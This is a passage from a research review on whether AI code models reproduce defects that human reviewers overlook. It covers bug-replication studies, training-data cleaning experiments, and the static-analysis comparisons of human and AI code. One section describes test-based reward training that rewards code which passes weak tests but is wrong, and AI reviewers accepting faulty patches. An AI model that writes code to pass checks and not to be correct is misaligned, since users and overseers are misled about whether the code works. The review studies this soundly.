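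Most of the wrong lines weren't copies of the historical bug. Jesse and colleagues read 401 of the larger Codex model's completions that matched neither the bug nor its fix, and judged 90 percent to be wrong. If the rest of those completions were wrong as often, about two thirds of the model's wrong lines were errors that the original programmers had not made. Many were probably bad guesses about what the next statement was supposed to do.

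The finding most favourable to the selection hypothesis is that the bugs Codex repeated were ones the original developers had been slow to fix. The median time to a fix was 265 commits where Codex wrote the bug, 106 where it wrote the fix, and 121 where it wrote neither. This could be because bugs that seem natural to people are also ones a model is likely to write. But a long-lived bug also has more time to get into copies of the file, which would have given Codex more chances to memorise it. Jesse and colleagues could not separate these explanations because OpenAI has not published Codex's training data.

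### Checking what the models had seen

Al-Kaswan and colleagues repeated the test on the same 16,899 pairs with small models whose training code is largely public: StarCoder2 (3, 7 and 15 billion parameters), SmolLM3 and Mellum-4B. All were trained on the Stack v2, so the researchers could check whether it contained each bug and each fix.

The search used an index of 50-character stretches of the corpus, taken every 50 characters through each file. Each query combined a statement with enough surrounding code to make 99 characters, so that any exact copy in the corpus would contain at least one indexed stretch. However, a matching stretch may not include the few characters that differ between the bug and the fix, so some pairs that appear to be in the corpus in both forms may be there in only one. A model that had seen neither version of a line may also have seen many similar lines.

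| Versions in the corpus | Pairs | Share | Mean commits to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11,286 | 67% | 4,735 |
| Fix only | 2,335 | 14% | 6,373 |
| Both | 2,169 | 13% | 9,328 |
| Bug only | 1,109 | 7% | 14,152 |
| All pairs | 16,899 | 100% | 6,169 |

Long-lived bugs were over-represented in the corpus, as expected from length-biased sampling. Across the combined groups, bugs in the corpus had taken an average of 10,960 commits to fix, compared with 5,016 for bugs that were not in it. The buggy versions that appear without their fixed counterparts are presumably mostly stale copies, since the original projects had fixed these bugs years before the corpus builders collected the code.

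Project size could explain part of the difference, because busy projects make more commits per month and others copy more of their code. But project size should also affect the pairs present only in fixed form, and their average is close to the overall figure.

A bigger problem is that the averages may depend on a few extreme cases. The medians that Jesse and colleagues reported for the same pairs imply that the typical bug took between 106 and 265 commits to fix. The overall mean of 6,169 is more than 20 times as high, so a small number of bugs must have very high counts, and a handful of very busy projects might account for the gaps between the groups. Medians for the four groups would help settle this, but Al-Kaswan and colleagues report only means.

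They then had the models complete each statement five times. In all four groups, models more often wrote the bug and never the fix than the fix and never the bug. This happened even when neither version was in the corpus, so copying those exact lines can't be the whole explanation. Models wrote the bug most often when the corpus contained only the bug, and least often when it contained neither version. Having only the fix in the corpus made StarCoder2 slightly more likely to write the fix and hardly helped SmolLM3. All three sizes of StarCoder2 behaved much the same.

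The rise in bugs with exposure looks like memorisation, but the groups may differ in other ways. An error that comes naturally to many programmers will appear in more files, and it will also be easier for a model to predict from everything else it has learned.

The effect of exposure seems to depend on the kind of bug. Where the fix changed a number, Mellum-4B gave the fix a higher average probability per token than the bug in 87 of 118 pairs when only the fix was in the corpus, but in 56 of 158 when only the bug was. Where the fix changed an operator, such as "less than" to "less than or equal to", all the models favoured the fix whichever version was in the corpus. A model can often infer the right operator from the surrounding code but may have to memorise an arbitrary number, which suggests that exposure matters most when the right code can't be inferred from context.

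### Scoring the fix higher but writing the bug

Al-Kaswan and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the buggy and fixed versions of each line. A model writes a line one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. These probabilities can be combined into a score for the line in several ways. The table shows how often the fix scored higher than the bug for the 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2 model.

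| Score | Neither in corpus | Fix only | Both | Bug only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 76% | 68% | 73% | 78% |
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | 57% | 62% | 51% | 44% |
| Arithmetic mean of token probabilities | 54% | 60% | 49% | 38% |

The two averages favour whichever version was in the corpus. But the lowest token probability, which reflects the model's least confident step, is higher for the fix in about three quarters of all pairs. Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that the model in some sense "knows" the fix should be more probable, but that random sampling during generation can still produce the bug.

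A simpler explanation is that the chance of a model writing a whole line depends on the product of all the line's token probabilities, not just the lowest one. Suppose a faulty line and its corrected version are identical until the last three tokens, which have probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 1 in the faulty line and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5 in the corrected one. The fix has the higher minimum, 0.3 against 0.25, but the product is 0.15 for the bug and 0.075 for the fix, so the model writes the bug twice as often.

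Counting pairs can also mislead, because it gives lines the model would almost never write the same weight as lines it would often write. For example, a model might give the fix a 0.2 percent chance and the bug a 0.1 percent chance in 60 of 100 pairs, and give the bug a 30 percent chance and the fix a 10 percent chance in the other 40. The fix is more probable in most pairs, but if the model completes each line once, it will produce about 12 bugs and 4 fixes. Something like this probably happened in the experiment, since for many pairs none of the model's five attempts matched either version.

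Oddly, the fix scored higher on lowest token probability more often when the model had seen only the bug (78 percent) than when it had seen only the fix (68 percent). Line length may explain this, because a longer line has more chances to contain an unlikely token. The fix was the longer version in 59 percent of the fix-only pairs but 48 percent of the bug-only pairs.

The completions are a better guide than the scores to which bugs end up in software. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that the scores could still be useful to a tool that generates several versions of a line and chooses one. A model can contain information that favours the fix even if it doesn't usually write the fix, so exposure to a bug doesn't have to determine the final code.

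### How often a wrong line matches the old bug

In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) report the much-quoted finding that 44.44 percent of the bugs models made were identical to the historical bug. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and StarCoder2, on 546 bugs from Defects4J, a widely used collection of real Java bugs. They looked only at the first line each model wrote and counted it as a bug if it resembled the old faulty line more than the fix. They did not run the code, so some of the lines counted as bugs may work correctly.

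The share of exact copies ranged from 15 percent for Gemma-7B to 83 percent for GPT-4o. Adding up the counts for all seven models gives 415 exact copies among 1,043 bugs, or 40 percent, a little below the published average.

Models also often reproduced the fix exactly, so neither figure alone shows a strong tendency to copy bugs. When a completion was closer to the fix, it matched the fix exactly in 495 of 1,054 cases, or 47 percent. Many exact matches to both fixes and bugs are to be expected, because there are often only a few natural ways to write a line. In this study, unlike the one by Jesse and colleagues, models wrote the exact fix somewhat more often than the exact bug. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers, did the same when Guo and colleagues tested it separately, with 76 exact fixes and 65 exact bugs.

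GPT-4o's training data probably included this collection. The model reproduced one of the two historical versions in 55 percent of the places with a known bug, but matched the real code in only 34 percent of the ordinary places chosen for comparison. For GPT-4, the figures were 23 and 30 percent. Guo and colleagues also tested newer bugs, from 2021 to 2023, which were less likely to be in the models' training data. The share of GPT-4o's bugs that were exact copies was 83 percent on the original collection and 21 percent on the newer bugs. For Gemma-7B, the shares were 15 and 19 percent.

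GPT-4 wrote exactly the right line in 30 percent of ordinary places in the code, but in only 12 percent of places where a programmer had once made a mistake. This difference also supports the idea that places with past bugs are misleading.

### Faulty lines are usually less predictable

If models tend to write predictable code, they should avoid many human bugs, because faulty lines tend to be surprising. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (Ray, Hellendoorn et al., 2015) examined 8,296 bug-fixing commits from ten Java projects. It measured surprise with a simple language model that estimates each token's probability from the few tokens before it and from patterns in the rest of the file. Surprise is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the probability of a typical token.

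When a fix replaced no more than two lines in a file, the faulty lines were about 1.7 bits more surprising than ordinary ones, so a typical token was roughly a third as probable. After the fix, surprise fell by about 1.6 bits. In one case, code in the network library Netty called a method named `setSuccess` where the same file had used `trySuccess` three times. The model gave the wrong name a much lower probability than the right one.

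But the groups overlap a lot. If both had bell-shaped distributions, the reported difference would mean that a random faulty line was more surprising than a random ordinary line about 65% of the time. In another case, a programmer copied a line about `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The model scored the faulty line as ordinary and the corrected line as 5.75 bits more surprising.

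*Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair* (2024) says it is well established that faulty code is less predictable than correct code. Jesse and colleagues found that Codex assigned bugs and their fixes about the same probability, which seems to contradict this. But they compared only lines that Codex had written, and a model rarely writes a line to which it assigns low probability. The model that Ray and colleagues used could also use the code after the faulty line, while Codex had only the code before it.

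The way a tool chooses tokens can filter out rare errors that the model has learned. Suppose programmers get a certain choice wrong 10 percent of the time, and a model has learned exactly these odds. A tool that always takes the most probable token will never make the mistake. A tool that samples at a temperature of 0.8, as Al-Kaswan and colleagues did, slightly raises the odds of the more probable tokens, so it will make the mistake 6 percent of the time. But if programmers make the mistake 60 percent of the time, the first tool will always make it, and the second will make it 62 percent of the time.

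Models should therefore make fewer of the slips that individual programmers make, while keeping the errors that most programmers share. Reviewers may well overlook a shared error, because they would have made it themselves. But a model would learn such an error because it is common, whether or not review and repair had removed other kinds of defect. A model could have learned the overflowing midpoint this way.

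Predictability is also a poor measure of how hard a defect is to see. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) points out that highly predictable code can still be hard to reason about if it has subtle dependencies, while a rare name or number can be hard for a model to predict but easy for a person to read. In the study by Cotroneo and colleagues, predictability did not distinguish the defects that escaped testing from the ones developers caught.

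### Experiments that change the training data

None of the completion studies shows that defects in training data cause defects in a model's output, because the researchers did not vary the training data. The studies include only bugs that somebody eventually found and that could be fixed by changing existing code, usually a single statement, so they leave out the defects that matter most to the selection hypothesis. Most of the models were small or are now old, and they had to continue a file without seeing the rest of the project or running any tests. Nobody asked reviewers to look for the bugs. According to earlier work that Jesse and colleagues cite, static analysis tools, which look for errors without running the code, failed to detect the single-statement bugs, but that does not show whether reviewers would miss them.

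A better way to establish cause is to change only the training data. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) did this in *Quality In, Quality Out* with a 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder. They trained it further on 4.4 million Python functions and had it write 551,641 new ones. Then they removed from the training data every function that contained a syntax error or had been flagged by the static analyser Semgrep, and repeated the process from the same starting model.

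| | Full training set | Cleaned training set |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged functions in the training set | 4.98% | 0% |
| Flagged functions in the output | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Syntax errors in the output | 7.13% | 6.68% |

Removing about 6 percent of the training examples cut the number of flagged functions in the output by 63 percent. This is good evidence that models reproduce faulty patterns from their training data, and do so in functions they have not seen before. The remaining flags may come from the model's original training on 2 trillion tokens, which Improta and colleagues left unchanged. The small drop in syntax errors suggests that some mistakes have little to do with faulty examples. (At least some of the invalid functions may have been incomplete or garbled output.)

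The experiment also resembles the selection hypothesis on a small scale, with Semgrep as the reviewer. Filtering out the problems that Semgrep detects produced a model that writes fewer of them. The two models were about equally good at writing the intended function, so there is no sign that errors outside Semgrep's rules became much rarer. If those errors stayed as common as before, Semgrep would catch a smaller share of all the faults in the output.

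That is an inference, because Improta and colleagues didn't count the errors that Semgrep misses. Many of Semgrep's 686 rules concern risky or untidy practices rather than code that gives wrong results. The filter would also have produced a model whose faults are harder for Semgrep to catch, but not necessarily harder for people to catch.

Other experiments also suggest that models write better code when their training data has fewer defects. Improta and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained models on a few hundred functions and varied the proportion that were vulnerable. As that proportion rose, the models wrote vulnerable code more often. In their review of 114 papers, He and colleagues report a pretraining experiment in which researchers removed code that failed to compile but kept the model, the amount of data and the training settings the same. The resulting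 model wrote correct programs more often. In another study in the review, training on a small set of security fixes checked by hand produced safer and more correct code than training on an unchecked set about 19 times as large.

These interventions support the claim that models reproduce some of the defects they are trained on, but they don't show that the effect is equally strong for every kind of defect. Most involved faults that a compiler or static analyser can find, or that researchers had inserted or labelled in advance. An insecure function call or an outdated command looks much the same wherever it appears, so a model can learn it from many examples, but a defect that depends on how two distant files interact may have no common pattern to learn.

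### A direct test

An experiment could test the hypothesis more directly by varying how long the defects in the training data had lasted. Researchers would collect bug–fix pairs from version histories and separate bugs fixed within, say, a month from those that took more than two years to fix. The groups would need to match in programming language, type of bug, size of the fix and how often the code runs. Qu's collection of 125,183 dated kernel bugs suggests there is enough material.

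The researchers would then build three training sets from the same files.

| Training set | Short-lived bugs | Long-lived bugs |
|---|---|---|
| A | Faulty version | Fixed version |
| B | Fixed version | Faulty version |
| C | Fixed version | Fixed version |

Sets A and B contain equal numbers of defects, so any difference between the resulting models should come from the kind of defect. Set C shows how many errors a model makes when trained on neither group of defects. The researchers would train identical models on each set several times to average out chance differences. They would then have the models write code for new tasks, because completing the original files would mainly test memorisation.

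Before any review, a separate team would use extensive tests, fuzzing and expert inspection to find defects in the new code, so that the researchers could count the ones reviewers missed. Reviewers would then read the changes under equal time limits, without knowing which model had written them or how many defects to expect. They should also see correct changes and human-written changes with known defects, because otherwise they might learn to flag everything.

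If the selection hypothesis is right, reviewers should catch a smaller share of model B's defects than of model A's. If the true catch rates were 46 and 22 percent, as in the invented comparison of human programmers and a model at the start, about 60 reviewed defects per model would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 40 and 30 percent, the same chance would require about 360 per model. These figures assume that each reviewer judges a different defect. Having several people judge the same defect would add less information than having each judge a different one.

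A null result could also be informative. If models A and B made the same kinds of errors in new code, training on long-lived defects would not have taught a general habit, and the argument would fail at the claim that models reproduce the skew. If they made different errors that reviewers caught equally often, the argument would fail at the assumption that long-lived defects are hard to see. To test learning without relying on this assumption, researchers could run a second version that sorts the training defects by how often reviewers missed them in an experiment, rather than by how long they lasted.

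One obstacle is the expense of pretraining several models from scratch. Further training an existing model, as Improta and colleagues did, is cheaper but leaves in place what the model has already learned. A model already trained on millions of long-lived defects may change little after training on a few thousand more, so the cheaper experiment could miss a real effect.

Nobody appears to have tested whether code models trained on maintained repositories learn to write defects that reviewers miss. In a review of 114 papers, He and colleagues sort the links between training data and generated code into twelve groups, none of which concerns how long a defect survived or whether reviewers had missed it. They also note that few studies isolate one property of the training data while holding everything else constant, including the model.

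## Other reasons AI-written defects may be hard to see

Reviewers might miss an unusually large share of a code model's errors even if subtle defects were no more common in its training corpus than in the code programmers first write. Both the way models generate code and the training they get after pretraining could have this effect.

### Errors that look like ordinary code

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis lists fourteen ways human programmers go wrong, including slips, overload and clinging to a first idea. Spinellis argues that in most of these cases a reviewer can probably find the fault by thinking about the code differently from its author. A model's errors consist of probable text, like everything else it writes, and don't come from such lapses, so they may contain nothing odd for a reviewer to notice.

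Spinellis argues this but doesn't measure it. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) reports some relevant measurements from four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On 164 short Python tasks, CodeLlama gave its tokens an average probability of 0.962 in programs that passed the tests and 0.956 in programs that failed. On 1,140 harder tasks, the average was higher in failing programs (0.956) than in passing ones (0.943). In one example, a program compared only neighbouring items in a list when it should have compared every pair, and the model's confidence in it was about the same as in a correct version.

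But human errors aren't very surprising either. In the Java projects Ray and colleagues studied, a random faulty line was more surprising than a random ordinary one roughly 65 percent of the time. Among the programs Rathnasuriya and Yang ranked by a similar measure, a failing one was more surprising than a passing one in 52 to 67 percent of pairs, depending on the model and tasks. The comparison is loose, because the second range covers whole programs scored by the same model that wrote them. Still, it suggests that any difference in plausibility between human and AI errors may be modest.

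If fluent code misleads reviewers, the same defect should be harder to see in a model's version of a program than in a person's. To test this, researchers could take the holiday program that accepts a negative number of days, have a model rewrite it with the flaw intact, and give each version to different reviewers. The selection hypothesis predicts no difference, since the defect is the same in both. The errors themselves might also look ordinary. In that case, errors made by a model trained on unmaintained code should be just as hard to see as those made by a model trained on maintained code.

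### What tests leave behind

After pretraining, companies often have a model attempt programming tasks and reward it when its code passes tests. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), for example, a code change gets a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, and the model never sees the tests.

Suppose a task asks for a function that divides a bill, in cents, among several people so that the shares add up to the total.

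```python
def split_bill(cents, people):
    share = cents // people    # defect: drops any remainder
    return [share] * people
```

A function splits money using Python's `//` operator, which divides and rounds down. It passes a test that splits 1,000 cents among four people and another that splits 900 among three, because the shares are exactly 250 and 300 cents. But if three people split 1,000 cents, it returns three shares of 333, and one cent is missing.

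Training might go as follows.

1. The model writes eight attempts. Three are correct, three drop the remainder, and two return a single share instead of a list.
2. The first six attempts pass the tests and score 1. The two that return a single share score 0.
3. A common training method compares each score with the group's average, which is 0.75. It makes the six passing attempts more likely and the two failing ones less likely.
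4. After many rounds, the model no longer returns a single share. The correct attempts and the ones that drop the remainder have always earned the same reward, so on average they remain equally common.

| | Correct | Drops the remainder | Returns one share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| After training | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The model now makes fewer errors, but the tests miss all of them, and it makes errors of this kind more often than before.

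Tests from real projects have similar gaps. SWE-bench Verified uses tests to check the patches (proposed code changes) that AI agents write for 500 issues from popular Python projects. One issue, in the web framework Django, involved passing a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. Twenty-five patches didn't convert the password to text first but passed because the tests used only text passwords. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests, which rejected 20 percent (2,184 of 11,041) of the patches from 30 agents that had passed the original tests.

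The top-scoring agent in that study failed the original tests on 21.2 percent of the issues. On another 16.6 percent, it passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones, so the original tests missed about 44 percent of its failures. That share could be higher for newer systems, which fail the original tests less often. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the leading system passed 97 percent of the benchmark by September 2026. If 5 percent of its passing patches were wrong, they would outnumber the patches that failed the tests.

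The stronger tests sometimes reject correct code, so 20 percent may be too high. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) rechecked 60 Django patches that the stronger tests had rejected and judged eight correct. It also found three wrong patches among 30 that had passed. That left 55 wrong patches, but for 32 of them the issue may not have required the behaviour that the test checked. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) estimated from a manual inspection that about 11 percent of the passing patches from three earlier agents were wrong.

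Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested what happens when such gaps affect training. Zhang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python tasks, using about three tests per task as the reward in one version and about a hundred different tests per task in the other. The version with few tests earned rewards for 2,821 programs that failed the larger set, and Zhang judged 48 percent of these to be genuinely wrong. (Many of the others had failed because of problems with the larger set of tests.)

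The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set did not grow during training, and the model had produced the same kinds of wrong answers before it. Zhang concludes that training with the weak tests left these errors uncorrected rather than introducing them. This matches the bill example, in which half of the passing attempts are wrong both before and after training. On new tasks, the two versions scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other, so the stronger tests made little difference to the model's ability, at least in a short run with a small model. However, *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that adding problems with weak tests harmed training.

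Human programmers also revise their code until the tests pass. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which novices' patches, like automatically generated ones, passed the tests they were written against but failed others. Training on tests would therefore make AI-written defects harder to see than human ones only if it filters out more errors than ordinary development does.

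### Do reviewers miss what tests miss?

Errors that pass tests are hard to notice in review only if reviewers tend to overlook the same errors that the tests miss. This seems likely when the reviewer and the test writer imagine the same ordinary inputs, such as a password made of text, or when an error involves distant parts of a program. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a patch that changed one function's output but left a second function expecting the old format. The patch passed because the tests checked only the first function. Reviewers of Chromium OS often missed defects that depended on distant code in this way.

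In March 2026, the research organisation METR published a study of how maintainers judge patches that pass tests. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues, written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they accepted only 68 percent of the human-written ones.

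METR used this 68 percent as a baseline, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34 percent of the time would get an adjusted score of 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) reports that before the adjustment, they rejected between half and two thirds of these patches, depending on the model. METR cautions against comparing the models directly with people, because each model had only one attempt, while human authors usually revise their patches after comments.

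Many of the rejected patches had no defect in the sense used here. Maintainers often rejected patches for poor quality, such as wordiness or ignoring the project's conventions. The two functional reasons for rejection were that the patch didn't properly fix the issue and that it broke other code. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as saying that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for basic functional errors. A software executive told LeadDev that rejections for breaking other code were rare.

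The maintainers noticed these functional errors by reading the code, without being able to run tests. So an experienced reviewer can see at least some of the errors that tests miss, which weakens the argument that training on tests produces hard-to-see defects. But the study doesn't show how many errors the maintainers also missed, because nobody planted known defects or searched the accepted patches for other errors.

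AI reviewers, at least, miss many of these errors. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review their 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones at three levels of effort. Every combination of model and effort accepted at least 45 percent of the wrong patches. The study didn't include errors that tests catch for comparison, so it doesn't show whether errors that pass tests are harder to see.

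Companies also train models on human ratings, which can favour code that looks right to the raters over code that is right.

### How later training could weaken an inherited skew

Running code can reveal defects that every reader has missed. If the tests for a binary search simulated a list of two billion elements, a model would lose its reward for writing the midpoint calculation that overflows, no matter how many copies of it the training corpus contained. Automatic analysis can provide a similar signal. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025), models rewarded partly on such analysis wrote safer and more functional code than models trained on security tests.

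Later training could also strengthen the skew. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to solve mathematical problems and found that reward-based training amplified patterns from the pretraining data. If code models behave similarly, a faulty pattern that passes the tests and appears in 60 percent of a model's attempts could come to appear in almost all of them.

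Zhao and colleagues also found that models of different sizes, pretrained on the same data, settled on different kinds of output. This is one reason to be cautious about the evidence that models reproduce historical bugs. Much of that evidence, including the work of Al-Kaswan and colleagues, comes from small pretrained models completing a single line. Leading models in 2026 have had far more training after pretraining. As agents, they can also read the rest of a project, run its tests and revise their code before a reviewer sees it, so an error that a small model writes in one pass may not reach the final version.

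More capable models still make errors, however. In Kadam's comparison of 13 current models, security and maintainability improved with capability, but the strongest agents wrote code that worked but was insecure on about four in ten tasks in a benchmark built from real repositories. This could be because training rewarded code for working and rarely checked whether it was safe, or because the models inherited vulnerabilities that people overlook.

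### Observations that would separate the causes

Each cause should start to lower the catch rate at a particular stage of training, and a different change should raise it again.

| Cause | When the effect should appear | What should raise the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Selection in version histories | Pretraining on maintained code | Replacing long-lived defects in the corpus with short-lived ones |
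| Probable code | Pretraining on any code | Rewriting the code in a less fluent style |
| Training on tests | Later training | Testing more inputs and more of the program |
| Training on human ratings | Later training | Giving raters more time or choosing more expert ones |

A simple first step would be to compare a model just after pretraining with its finished version. Some developers publish both, and Rathnasuriya and Yang used such pairs for two model families. Reviewers would check faulty code that the two versions wrote for the same tasks. If they caught unusually few of the pretrained model's errors, later training could not be the whole explanation. If they caught unusually few errors only in the finished version's code, later training alone could be the cause, or it could have removed the noticeable errors and left subtle ones inherited from pretraining.

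To separate those two possibilities, researchers could extend the proposed experiment in which training set A contains short-lived defects and training set B contains long-lived ones. They would train a model on each set, then train each further with either weak or strong tests, which gives four models. If only selection matters, reviewers should catch fewer of model B's defects than model A's with either kind of test. If only the tests matter, weak tests should lower the catch rate equally for A and B. A gap between A and B that appears only with weak tests would mean that models learn the skew from their training sets but strong tests remove it. If reviewers caught the same low share of defects from all four models, the fluency of the code would be a likelier cause, which the rewriting experiment could check.

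Another test would be to have a model write code for a newly invented library. Nobody has reviewed or repaired programs that use the library, so the model can't have learned a skewed set of mistakes in calling its functions. The model would still write fluent code and have the habits it learned from tests and ratings. If reviewers missed as large a share of its mistakes with the new library as with an equally complex, long-established one, selection in version histories probably wouldn't be the main reason they miss such mistakes.

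## How defects in AI-written code differ from human ones

If the selection hypothesis is right, a larger share of the defects in AI-written code should be ones that people overlook. The best baseline is unreviewed human code for the same task, because review and repair change the mix of defects. The published studies use slightly different methods. Some run automatic checkers over human and AI versions of the same functions, and others follow AI-written changes after real projects have merged them.

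### The same functions, written by people and by models

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared 507,044 Python and Java functions from public GitHub projects with versions that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote from a short description of each function. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), by the same researchers, added 280,518 C functions, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in place of ChatGPT. The Python and Java warning counts are the same in both papers, so the second doesn't confirm the first.

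The counts come from the static analysers Pylint for Python, PMD for Java and Clang-Tidy for C, with style and documentation rules switched off. Semgrep checked all three languages for security problems. The table shows the share of functions with at least one warning.

| | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, general warnings | 55% | 39% | 61% | 62% |
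| Java, general warnings | 34% | 35% | 70% | 27% |
| C, general warnings | 46% | 42% | 49% | 46% |
| Python, security warnings | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java, security warnings | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C, security warnings | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

The general warnings don't favour people or models consistently. The security warnings do in Python and Java, where all three models did worse than the human programmers. Cotroneo and colleagues concluded in 2025 that AI-generated code has more high-risk vulnerabilities, and in those two languages the models had up to 10.9 times as many high-severity warnings. In C the order was reversed. Human code had 13,565 high-severity warnings, mostly about buffer overflows, and the models had between 5,941 and 11,491. (Part of Qwen's good result in C comes from the 16 percent of its answers that were empty or not valid code, since Semgrep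 can't find a vulnerability in those.)

The kinds of warning differed more than the totals. The researchers sorted the general warnings into six categories by the correction each would need. More than half of the human Python warnings fell into the interface category, which covers how a function deals with other code. Most of these came from one Pylint rule, which flags code that uses part of another object when that part's name begins with an underscore. By convention, the underscore marks the part as internal, but programmers often use such parts on purpose. This rule produced 202,259 warnings, or 47 percent of all warnings for the human Python code.

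The models' most common fault in Python was the unused argument, an input that a function accepts and then ignores. Pylint found about 27,000 of these in the human code, 33,000 in ChatGPT's, 112,000 in DeepSeek-Coder's and 213,000 in Qwen's. In Java, the models also left in debugging code, such as statements that print a variable's value. Semgrep flagged this 1,948 times in the human functions and 17,533 times in DeepSeek-Coder's.

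The study's design probably explains some of the unused arguments. The researchers gave DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen the original function's name and parameter list, but not the surrounding project. The original programmer knew what each parameter was for, while a model working from a two-sentence description may have to accept a parameter without enough information to use it.

Small choices also decide who looks better. Human Python functions averaged 12.8 lines and ChatGPT's 6.8, so a count per function favours ChatGPT.

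| Python warnings | Human | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Per 100 functions | 150 | 65 |
| Per 100 lines | 12 | 10 |
| Per 100 lines, without the underscore rule | 6 | 9 |

Leaving out one debatable rule and counting by the line turns ChatGPT's large lead into a deficit.

Improta and colleagues think the models' short functions leave out error handling, unusual cases and checks on input. Missing input checks are among the flaws that Chromium OS reviewers most often overlooked, so these omissions are the part of the comparison that most resembles the selection hypothesis. But the researchers inferred the omissions largely from the size and structure of the code and did not test whether the functions worked. Some human functions may be longer because they do more than their descriptions mention. And if the published human versions contain the checks, the models can't have learned to omit them by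 imitating those versions.

### A newer model

All of these models are old or small by the standards of late 2026. Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, on 600 of the functions, 200 in each language. They drew these from functions on which at least two of the earlier models had each received three or more warnings and had at least one type of problem in common.

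| | Human | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| General warnings, Python | 62.0% | 63.0% |
| General warnings, Java | 57.5% | 64.5% |
| General warnings, C | 72.0% | 68.5% |
| Security warnings, Python | 15.5% | 28.0% |
| Security warnings, Java | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| Security warnings, C | 40.0% | 46.5% |

Claude's functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java, and about four fifths as long in C. The general warnings for its code also fell into much the same categories as those for human code. The surplus of unused arguments and empty scaffolding therefore seems specific to certain models rather than common to all AI-written code.

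The difference in security was clear only in Python, where Semgrep found 26 cases in which Claude's code could let an attacker run operating system commands, compared with 8 in the human code. The test may exaggerate this gap because the researchers selected functions that were difficult for other models, but not necessarily for people.

### What the warnings leave out

Most of the general warnings are not about defects in the sense used here. An unused argument usually leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, and many code editors grey it out. When it does matter, such as when a function ignores the time limit it was given, the warning shows where the problem is. Taken at face value, a surplus of such slips counts against the selection hypothesis, since people notice these errors easily and the models wrote many of them.

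It doesn't count for much, though, because these tools miss most of the defects that the hypothesis concerns. An analyser can only have a rule for a mistake that somebody has already recognised and described. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* gives an example from GPT-3.5, which was asked to write a Python function that checks whether the keys of a dictionary (a table of labelled values) are all lower-case text or all upper-case text. The function tests whether the first key is lower-case. Numbers have no case, so if that key is a number, the function crashes instead of giving the correct answer, which is "no".

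Pylint flags an unnecessary `else` after a `return` in this function. That warning was among the five most common in Python code from the human programmers and from each of the three models. A count of warnings would include the harmless `else` but not the crash. A reviewer who pictures a dictionary with string keys might also miss the crash.

CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, has reported 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written changes as in human ones. The figure counts only issues that a review tool flagged, so it leaves out any defects the tool missed.

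The security warnings are closer to real defects, and some of their types roughly match those in the Chromium OS review records. The next table gives the number of Semgrep findings in C.

| Type of finding | Human | gpt-oss-20b | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder | Missed share, Chromium OS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 29,200 | 22,500 | 16,800 | 14,200 | 28% |
| Race condition | 3,100 | 5,200 | 6,600 | 3,700 | 12% |
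| Dangerous function | 8,600 | 5,700 | 11,000 | 6,900 | 0% |

All three models wrote fewer buffer overflows and more race conditions than people did. Chromium OS reviewers missed a smaller share of race conditions than of buffer overflows, so the models' errors shifted, if anything, towards those that reviewers are more likely to catch.

One type of Java vulnerability, however, is some evidence that models learn to write defects that reviewers miss. In a path traversal, a program fails to check a file name that a user supplies, so the user can reach files that should be off limits. Semgrep found 14 of these in the human code, 2,886 in ChatGPT's and 3,738 in DeepSeek-Coder's. Chromium OS reviewers missed most of the recorded defects of this general kind. But Qwen's code had only 4 path traversals, although Qwen also trained on an enormous amount of public code. If all the models had learned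 this defect from maintained repositories, their counts ought to be more similar.

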